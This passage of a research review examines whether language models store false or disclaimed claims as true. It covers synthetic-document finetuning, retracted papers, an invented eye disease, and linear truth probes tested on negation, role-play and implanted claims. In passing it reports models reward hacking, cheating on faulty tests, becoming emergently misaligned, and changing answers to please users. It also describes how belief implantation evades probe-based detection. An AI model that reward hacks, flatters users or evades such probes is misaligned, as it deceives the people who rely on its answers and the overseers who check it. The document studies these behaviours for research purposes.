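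The effects also weakened after Haiku received more realistic training as an assistant. Once it had been trained on examples of good answers, the denials no longer affected reward hacking in the office tasks. Some of the reduction remained after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and receives scores. The document sets ran to 92 million and 150 million tokens, so a few denials scattered through pretraining data might have very little effect.

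*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents can change what a behaviour means to a model. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The claim that the model absorbed from them did not determine how it generalised from being rewarded for cheating, so such claims are limited evidence, in either direction, of how a model will behave.

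Some developers now add synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining data. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a capable model might recognise these documents as fabricated, because nothing else in its training data refers to them, and come to distrust its creators. One commenter proposes telling the model that the documents are synthetic, and doubts that this would make them less effective. If so, the tendency to store claims as true despite such labels would be useful, because developers could be honest about the documents and keep their effect. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea. According to another comment, such pretraining uses 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, compared with about 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

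### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its support for the findings, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The retraction notice is a detached qualifier published after the paper, so earlier copies lack it, as do articles that cited the paper in good faith.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports that none of nine freely available AI tools could consistently recognise retracted research. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. None of the three products marketed for scientific work, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, produced a single fully correct set of answers. The tools most often cited the retracted studies without a warning, and asking directly about an article's status did not solve the problem.

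In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best of the three at identifying which article a question was about, and a model that doesn't recognise an article can't repeat its findings, whether or not it knows about the retraction. DeepSeek's low count may therefore reflect a failure to recognise the articles rather than caution.

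Neither set of counts separates what a model learned in training from what it read in web search results while answering. A bad answer could come from a model that trained on the paper before its retraction, from one that trained on both the paper and the retraction notice but failed to connect them, or from a search that returned the paper without the notice. Only the second case would support the hypothesis. To isolate that case, researchers would need to switch off web search and use papers whose retraction notices were already common in the model's training data.

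### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show students how information gets into language models. She describes in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, how she planted the word in blogs and in preprints, papers posted online before peer review. The preprints contained blatant warnings: a lead author whose name means roughly "the lying loser", an admission in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, and thanks in the acknowledgements to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

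Several chatbots nevertheless treated the condition as real. When a user described red eyelids, they suggested it only after ruling out allergies and other common causes and learning that the user spent a lot of time looking at screens.

This resembles the disclaimer experiments, because the qualifier was detached from the claims and apparently had no effect on the models. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. But she also told Scientific American that the chatbots picked up the blogs and preprints immediately. A new page can't affect a model's weights until a developer trains on it, so a quick response fits web retrieval better than training. She also mentions that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time, and she describes no test with web search switched off.

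If retrieval was responsible, the error arose when the chatbots read their sources. They may have seen only a title, a summary or a blog post, or they may have read the admission and ignored it. Later, a peer-reviewed article cited the preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, without any warning. A chatbot could then repeat the claim from that article without ignoring a qualifier.

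## Truth probes and the problem of negation

A truth probe works on a model's activations instead of its answers, so it might show whether the model has stored a denied claim as true. But several early probes failed on sentences containing "not", which made them useless for this purpose.

### Building a probe

Researchers start with a set of statements that are clearly true or clearly false, usually about half of each. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used about 1,500 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France". For the false sentences, they drew the wrong countries in the same proportions as the right ones, so that a country's name, such as "China", would not indicate whether a sentence was true.

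Researchers give the model one statement at a time. The model computes a list of numbers for every token at each layer, and the researchers keep one list per statement. They usually take it from the last token, often the full stop, because the model has not processed the whole sentence before that point.

To check this choice, Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, but replaced some of its activations with those it produced for the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE".

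Let h be the activations for a statement, μ their average over the training statements, and w a list of weights of the same length. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results to get a score. The function σ converts this score into a number between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above zero. The weights w define the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses logistic regression to find w, adjusting the weights until p fits the labels. Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler method that subtracts the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones.

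Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each list. Suppose an invented model has only two:

| Training statement | Label | h | h − μ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (5, 8) | (1, 3) | 14 |
| Tokyo is in Japan. | True | (5, 6) | (1, 1) | 6 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (3, 4) | (−1, −1) | −6 |
| Tokyo is in France. | False | (3, 2) | (−1, −3) | −14 |

The overall average μ is (4, 5). The true statements average (5, 7) and the false ones (3, 3), so w is (2, 4). If "Madrid is in Spain" has the activations (4.5, 6), its score is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5, and p is about 0.99.

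The probe would also give a score to a statement about a bridge the model had never heard of, because it has no output for "unknown". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) criticise the assumptions behind existing methods and propose a probe with more than two classes.

Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for classifying a statement as true, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many statements.

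Because a probe has thousands of numbers to choose from, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes would also find a pattern in a model with random weights. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals when Llama 3.1 8B had random weights, and all four scored 1.0 when it had its real weights. The pattern must therefore come from the model's training.

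### Why negation is the critical test

A probe that sorts true from false affirmative sentences may be detecting association rather than truth. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so a model that recorded only how closely a city and a country are associated would give the probe enough information to sort sentences like "Paris is in France." "Paris is not in France" is false, but the association is as strong as before. A probe that tracks association or familiarity would therefore still label the sentence true, while one that tracks truth would label it false.

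The probability a model assigns to a text has the same problem. For statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that the largest Llama 2 model gave it. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Kassner and Schütze found the same kind of mistake in BERT.

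Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claim. These probes separated true from false statements well on some affirmative sets, but did worse than chance on some sets where true statements tended to be improbable. Probes trained on factual statements did better overall, which suggests that the model represents more than how likely a text is.

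A probe that measures association instead of truth could produce false support for the hypothesis. A model trained on thousands of documents denying that the Tarvel Bridge collapsed would strongly associate the bridge with a collapse. The probe would classify "The Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962" as true, even if the model had learned perfectly that the bridge did not collapse.

### Early failures

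In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced earlier that year. The probe was a small four-layer neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They trained it on activations from LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, and tested it on topics it had not been trained on.

| Test statements | No negated statements in training | Negated statements from another topic added |
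|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 81.0–82.6% | not reported |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2–76.6% | not reported |
| Companies, negated | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

The ranges cover three layers near the end of the model. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. A badly placed threshold would only have pulled accuracy down towards 50 per cent, so where scores were well below that, the probes must often have ranked false negated statements above true ones, as an association probe would.

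The added training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, yet accuracy on the negated ones remained poor. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data. But for the test on scientific facts, the training data contained only 550 negated statements, all about companies, and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could fit nearly all of it without handling "not" correctly. They acknowledged that more negated examples would probably produce better probes.

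Marks and Tegmark responded by training linear probes on three sizes of Llama 2, using simpler statements. Probes trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities did better on negated sentences about Spanish words than probes trained on only the affirmative city sentences. Since the topic had changed, the probes could not have relied on facts about particular cities. Probes on the larger models also transferred better between kinds of statement.

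The researchers then compared the directions that separated true from false in affirmative and negated sentences about cities. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the two directions were opposite. They were at right angles further on and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model first represents something like close association, and later a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both kinds of sentence.

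They also tested whether the model used the directions their probes had found. If it did, adding a direction to the activations of a false statement should make the model treat the statement as true. On their scale, 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found using affirmative and negated sentences about cities scored 0.85 on statements about Spanish words, compared with 0.77 for one found using only the affirmative sentences.

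This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, but weaker evidence that the direction represents truth. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same test, even though it separated true statements from false ones poorly. That score may be partly due to the test statements, since nearly all the true ones were also the more probable ones.

### Two truth directions

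Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures with two directions. A general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every sentence. A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences but from true to false in negated ones. They approximate the activations of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Each topic has one average μ for its affirmative sentences and another for its negated ones. The researchers choose the t_G and t_P that bring this approximation as close as possible to the real activations.

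In the invented two-number model, t_G could be (1, 0) and t_P could be (0, 2). The probe trained on affirmative sentences, with weights (2, 4), then gives these scores:

| Typical statement | Truth | h − μ | As numbers | Score from affirmative-only probe | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | t_G + t_P | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | −t_G − t_P | (−1, −2) | −10 | −1 |
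| Paris is not in Japan. | True | t_G − t_P | (1, −2) | −6 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | False | −t_G + t_P | (−1, 2) | 6 | −1 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong. In its training data, t_G and t_P always pointed the same way, so training didn't favor either one and the probe used their sum. Negation reverses t_P, and because t_P is larger than t_G in this example, it determines the probe's answer. t_G alone separates all four sentences correctly, so the activations do contain the information needed to classify them.

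The equation also shows when an affirmative-only probe will work. If it subtracts the average false activations from the average true ones, its weights are 2(t_G + t_P). A typical true negated statement then gets the score

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The score is negative if t_P is longer, zero if they are equally long, and positive if t_G is longer. The equation fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw. True and false affirmative sentences differ along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated sentences differ along t_G − t_P. These two directions are nearly opposite when t_P is much longer than t_G, at right angles when they are equally long, and nearly the same when t_G is much longer.

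Bürger and colleagues tested the account on six topics, including chemical elements and inventors' home countries. They left out one topic at a time and learned both directions from the others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, t_G separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. For t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative sentences and close to 0 for negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. Statements joined by "and" or "or" and sentences translated into German did not require a third direction of similar importance.

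Negated sentences still need a slightly different threshold from affirmative ones, so Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that also accounts for whether a sentence is negated. It was right 93.9 per cent of the time on new topics. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mix of sentences scored 94.6 per cent. On simple statements, then, the improvement over earlier probes seems to come mainly from including enough negated sentences in the training data. The new classifier did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or".

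After the researchers removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on one subject may therefore pick up a feature specific to that subject.

### Changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues mainly examined layer 12 of their 32-layer model, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Poulis and colleagues later trained probes at every layer of a similar Llama 3.1 model. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities classified other sentences of the same kind almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was about 0, meaning that they almost always scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes in the middle layers handled negated sentences well, even though they were also trained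 without any.

They also measured how much of the difference between true and false statements lay along each of the two directions:

| Part of the model | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Affirmative-only probe on negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | Reversed |
| Layer 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Between reversal and success |
| Middle layers | Falling | Larger than t_P | Mostly correct |

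Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions at layer 12 reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth. This doesn't contradict the equation, but it means the lengths of t_G and t_P depend on the layer. In the early layers, an accurate probe for affirmative sentences could therefore be close to the association probe described above.

The choice of layer also complicates a claim by Bao and colleagues. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

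| Model | Topics with an AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They argue that the failures come from inconsistency within the weaker models, not from limitations of the probes. The trend supports this, as does the better transfer that Marks and Tegmark found in larger models. But an AUROC just above 0.5 counts as a success in this table, though a probe with that score is nearly useless in practice. They also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so probing a later layer of the same model might have given a better result. Their test therefore can't show that a model lacks a consistent representation of truth.

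The prompt can also change a probe's accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question became much less accurate at some layers, even for simple facts about cities. On statements about how many of the listed cities are in a country, a probe trained on lists of two scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model did represent whether the statements about five cities were correct, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had found. These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

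### Truth by definition, in logic and in fiction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) tested whether one direction covers several kinds of truth. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds, and took a fifth set, of ethical statements, from an existing collection.

| Kind of truth | True statement | False counterpart |
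|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

In the ethical set, a user described an action, and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

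The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Within each kind of truth, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. A probe trained on one kind also worked well on the others; one trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. The researchers had chosen the layer and type of probe that transferred best across these datasets, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on new data. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

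In the four sets that Gemini wrote, the "negations" are all false, and only some contain "not". The sets therefore lack systematic examples of true negated sentences, such as "Peter Pan is not a pirate". A probe could score well on these sets by rating a statement as true if its words belong together and it contains no "not", but it would then rate the Peter Pan sentence as false. So strong transfer between these sets does not show that a probe would pass the test that earlier probes failed. The ethical set tests negation better, because "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

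The transfer between empirical and fictional truth matters more for the hypothesis. A probe trained on facts about the real world, such as "Paris is in France", also classifies statements that are true only in a story, such as "Peter Pan can fly", as true, and a probe trained on fictional statements does the same for real facts. A high probe score for "The Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962" would therefore not show whether the model represented the collapse as a real event or as an event in a novel.

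Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed on two other sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one set, a model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. On this second set, the probes followed neither literal truth, which would have given an AUROC close to 0 because the labels were reversed, nor the user's expectation, which would have given one close to 1.

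A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, so a general truth direction existed even though training on a single kind of truth did not reliably find it. Ying and colleagues propose that models have truth directions ranging from very general to very specific. To test this, they removed the information about one kind of truth from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. These probes still worked on the kind of statement they were trained on but transferred to only some of the others. Different kinds of truth therefore seem to share some directions but not others.

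Their results also show that a common way of comparing probes can mislead. Two probes may point in very different directions mainly because they differ along the thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. A measure that gives those dimensions little weight predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (r² = 0.98), while the ordinary measure of the angle between two directions did much worse (r² = 0.56). Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary measure when they found that asking about correctness turned some truth directions by almost 90 degrees, so the drop in accuracy is better evidence of a real change than the angle is.

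The best direction for detecting truth may not be the one a model uses to answer questions. Ying and colleagues found some evidence of this when they shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Shifts along most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers, while shifts along the general direction reduced it. The effects were small and depended on the test, which consisted of factual questions.

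### What a failed probe shows

If one probe fails and another succeeds on the same activations, the problem is only with the first probe. This happened with the probes that Bürger and colleagues trained only on affirmative sentences. Truth was readable in the activations for negated sentences, but the training data had not led the probes to the right direction. Poulis and colleagues found that moving to a later layer can fix the same error, which again shows that the model had the information somewhere.

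It is harder to show that the problem lies in the model. Researchers would have to train probes at every layer on plenty of true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and find that none worked on new examples. They would also need to check whether the model could judge the same statements correctly in its answers. Even then, the model could represent truth in a way that no linear probe can read, or spread it across several tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, only three layers and few negated examples, so the failures they reported can't show how much of the problem lies in the model.

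These experiments test how a model represents a statement while reading it, but the hypothesis concerns what a model keeps after training. Testing it requires applying the probe to a finetuned model, and finetuning can change the directions the probe relies on. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth were worse at detecting agreement with mistaken users in chat models than in the same models before chat training. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after. A probe trained on the original model might therefore give wrong results on the finetuned one.

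For the Tarvel Bridge, researchers could train a probe on affirmative and negated statements about many unrelated subjects, check that it works in the finetuned model, and then apply it to two sentences:

| What the finetuned model has stored | "The Tarvel Bridge collapsed in 1962." | "The Tarvel Bridge did not collapse in 1962." |
|---|---|---|
| The collapse as true | High score | Low score |
| The denial as true | Low score | High score |
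| No verdict, and the probe responds to association | High score | High score |

A high score for the first sentence would fit both the first row and the last, so distinguishing them also requires the score for the negated sentence.

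## Probes on fiction, role-play and implanted claims

In the test where probes classified "Peter Pan can fly" as true, each statement was given without any earlier text. When a conversation or story comes before the statement, the probe's score can change, and the size of the change seems to depend on how the earlier text presents the claim.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, took probe readings at several points in a conversation. Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn as if the model had given it, and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then gave each answer a score φ. For questions q with a factual answer a⁺ and a non-factual answer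 a⁻, they computed

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall, and negative when the non-factual ones do.

In the first experiment, a user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two questions with wrong answers followed, including one that placed all Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end, the margin on new science questions had turned negative. The researchers had trained this probe only on questions with no conversation before them, so it may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the factual one. For the main experiments, they therefore used a second probe, trained on questions both with and without the opposite-day conversation to find a direction that favoured the factual answer in both settings.

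They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

| Conversation | Questions | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
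| Consciousness | The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Reversed |
| Chakras | General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Chakras | Chakras | 77.8% | 0% | Reversed |

The consciousness result depends on counting "no" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). That is disputable, but the margin reversed on the less ambiguous chakra questions too. It also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

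In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. The stable readings on general facts are consistent with that.

The readings changed much less after explicit fiction, where a user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect on the margin for related questions. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares the tested model's name, had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations had.

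The request for a story is a detached qualifier, and the model seems to have taken it into account throughout a long text. But the stories also differed from the conversations in who made the claims. The model made them in its own voice when answering a user, whereas a narrator or character made them in the stories. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to use the same text with and without it.

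The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and almost absent in one with 4 billion. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, showed the opposite-day reversal but answered the harder questions too unreliably for the other tests. The researchers used only a few conversations. Because they read the activations after the answer, they could not directly test whether those activations affect what the model says. They also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

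None of this involved training, so it concerns only how models represent claims in context. It still matters for testing finetuned models, because an earlier conversation on the same subject could reverse a probe's reading without any change to the weights.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

A model playing Charles Darwin will deny knowing about DNA. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a role also changes the model's representation of what is true. They used ten historical figures and five general types of people from past eras. For each, they compared claims that are false today but that the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, with false claims the character would have rejected. Since both kinds are false and cover the same topics, a difference between their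 scores should reflect the character's beliefs rather than the facts.

The researchers trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and adjusted the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B a character in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character and the limits of their knowledge;
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt;
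- finetuning on 300 questions answered in character;
- "character training", which taught the model to prefer answers written in character over its own ordinary ones, then finetuned it on self-descriptions written as the character.

For comparison, they tested models whose narrow training had caused emergent misalignment. To measure how firmly a model held a claim, they presented it as the model's previous reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

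| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended | Answers that relied on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The two kinds of prompt also changed what the model said but changed the probe readings little. Failure to take on the role does not explain the weak effect. When asked who it was, the model gave the character's identity every time with the system prompt and 98.4 per cent of the time after finetuning.

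Role-play still affected the scores, which fell less for claims the character would have believed than for claims the character would have rejected. This was true of all 15 characters with system prompts and ordinary finetuning, and of 14 with character training. Putting unrelated facts or facts about other characters in the prompt did not have the same effect. The model therefore represents something about what Darwin would believe, but it does not represent his errors the way it represents ordinary facts. After finetuning on a character's answers, the character's errors scored 0.43 on average, while claims that were both true and known at the time scored 0.86.

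Finetuning had raised the score by only 0.05, so the outdated beliefs must have scored nearly 0.4 beforehand, well above the average for false statements. This may be because old books assert these beliefs and modern books still repeat them to reject them, which would give the hypothesis some support. Another possible reason is that subtle scientific errors always score higher than crude errors, such as placing Chicago in Canada.

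The character-trained model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned one, although its probe score had risen less than half as much. Firm defence of a claim is therefore not a reliable sign that the model represents it as true. The comparison is rough, however, because the character-trained model still had a system prompt assigning it a persona when the researchers challenged it, and because the claims differed. The 0.28 rise in probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while the behavioural figures for the misaligned model cover 13 categories of statement.

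Misalignment training also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 would mean no change, so the researchers trained new probes on each finetuned model. Probes trained on the original model showed an equal or larger rise, so retraining the probes is unlikely to have caused it.

It is unclear why roles barely changed these readings when Lampinen and colleagues' conversations reversed the readings in their study. The difference in measures may be one reason, since a margin can turn negative as soon as the wrong answers score slightly higher than the right ones, even if both are far from the usual score for a fact. Another may be that Lampinen and colleagues' conversations discussed at length the claims the researchers later tested, whereas a system prompt for Darwin mainly describes who he is. The position of the statement is a less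 likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they put their statements in the model's reply instead of the user's message.

Of these tests, finetuning on a character's answers is the closest to training with a qualifier, because the model learns the statements as part of a role. The small rise fits Slocum and colleagues' suggestion that training a model to pretend changes how it plays a role rather than what it ordinarily believes. But the training may have been too weak to implant the tested claims, since it used 300 examples rather than 40,000 documents, and the examples were meant to teach a character rather than those claims.

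### Familiar fiction and meaningless names

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of familiar and unfamiliar inventions on 21 open models. Most models were trained on a lot of text about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, but none about a city called Norminsk. The statements tested covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words.

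| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| True | The city of Surat is located in India. |
| False | The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic. |
| Fictional | The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean. |
| Synthetic | The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates. |

The researchers asked how a model's judgement of real facts would change if one group of invented statements counted as true. In the first of two tests, they trained a probe to separate true statements from all the others, then relabelled either the fictional or the synthetic statements as true and retrained it. The model and its activations stayed the same, and only the probe's boundary moved. Depending on where the invented statements lie relative to the facts, a boundary redrawn to include them can exclude some of the facts.

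For the second test, they put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt, followed by a true statement, and asked whether that statement was true, false or neither. In both tests, they measured the retraction rate, which is the share of true statements first counted as true that no longer were after the change. If a model first accepted 900 true statements and then accepted only 540 of them, the rate would be 360/900, or 0.4.

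Synthetic statements generally disrupted judgements of real facts more than fictional statements did, especially in the prompting test, where retraction rates often exceeded 0.5. Reading 100 sentences about places like Norminsk gives a careful reader no reason to doubt that Surat is in India. Some of the models may only have become more inclined to choose "neither", which would be a less serious failure than losing a belief.

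The errors also differ from those the hypothesis predicts, because the models rejected true statements instead of accepting false ones. The difference between the two kinds of invention is more useful, and it fits the idea that models learn a settled way to represent famous fiction from text about it. If so, a test with Hogwarts or Bikini Bottom may overstate how well a model would handle an obscure invention like the Tarvel Bridge. However, Dies and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they judged familiarity by how well known the fiction was.

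### What the probed models had trained on

Neither these readings nor those from the finetuned models described below come from models trained on documents labelled false. Slocum and colleagues measured the effect of their disclaimers through the models' answers.

| Study | Claims tested | Training on those claims | Qualifier during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Claims from conversations and stories | None by the researchers | None |
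| Dies and colleagues | Real, fictional and synthetic statements | None by the researchers | None |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Beliefs of historical characters | Answers in character, for some models | A role, but no statement that the claims are false |
| Slocum and colleagues | Implanted claims | False documents | None |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Implanted claims and claims in a prompt tag | False documents | None, though some documents followed a tag presenting the claim as a fact |

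The readings are therefore only indirect evidence for or against the hypothesis. They show how a model represents an implanted claim when the documents contain no disclaimer. The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that adding one would leave this representation largely unchanged.

### Standard probes on implanted claims

For their standard test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the finetuned Llama model, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. They then turned each multiple-choice question about the implanted subject into two statements, one with the implanted answer (such as baking a cake at 450°F) and one with the real answer (350°F). They counted a question as evidence of belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false.

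By this measure, the models represented most of the implanted claims as true, except for the egregious ones. They now represented the displaced facts as false, so finetuning had both added the new claims and changed how the models represented the old ones.

These results don't fully separate belief from association, because the measure compares two rival answers instead of a claim and its negation. The researchers checked that their probes worked on other sets of simple true and false statements, but adding "Bakers do not normally bake cakes at 450°F" would test more directly whether the model believes the claim.

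Putting a false claim in the prompt had much the same effect on the probe, which classified most of these claims as true. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the one that worked best. The prompted models often gave up the claims when challenged, so a high probe reading can accompany a belief that the model gives up easily. The finetuned models also passed the behavioural challenges, which makes their probe readings more convincing.

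These persuasive prompts affected the readings more than Sturgeon and colleagues' character prompts seem to have. One difference is that the persuasive prompts were written to convince the model that the claim was true, while the character prompts gave it a character to play. The two teams used different claims and scales, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the kind of frame matters.

### Adversarial probes

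An implanted claim could resemble a fact along the direction a standard probe finds and still differ from it along another. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked for any single direction that would reveal the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B by finetuning, and also included 20 facts they had not implanted.

They trained an adversarial probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, with the correct labels, then tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe in the standard test learned from general knowledge, with no examples of implanted falsehoods. The adversarial probe learned from 19 or 20 of them, so it could use any feature they shared that also worked on a subject it had not seen.

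The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. In the two most plausible classes, it failed on all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could distinguish the model's representations of these claims from those of real knowledge. However, they searched only one layer of a fairly small model, and a search with more subjects, or at another layer, might find a probe that can.

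A probe's success is also hard to interpret, because two groups of statements can differ in ways other than whether the model believes them. Suppose all the false documents had the word "astonishing" in their first sentence and ordinary pages rarely did. The model might store the implanted claims with a trace of that style. A probe could then pick out all of them, even if the model was as confident in them as in any fact.

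The implanted *true* claims were a control. If the probe had only recognised the style of synthetic documents, it should have classified these claims as false too. When the researchers removed them from the training data, the probe became better at identifying false claims about events before the cutoff, presumably because it could now use features of synthetic text. Even then, it missed all the false claims about events after the cutoff and some about earlier events.

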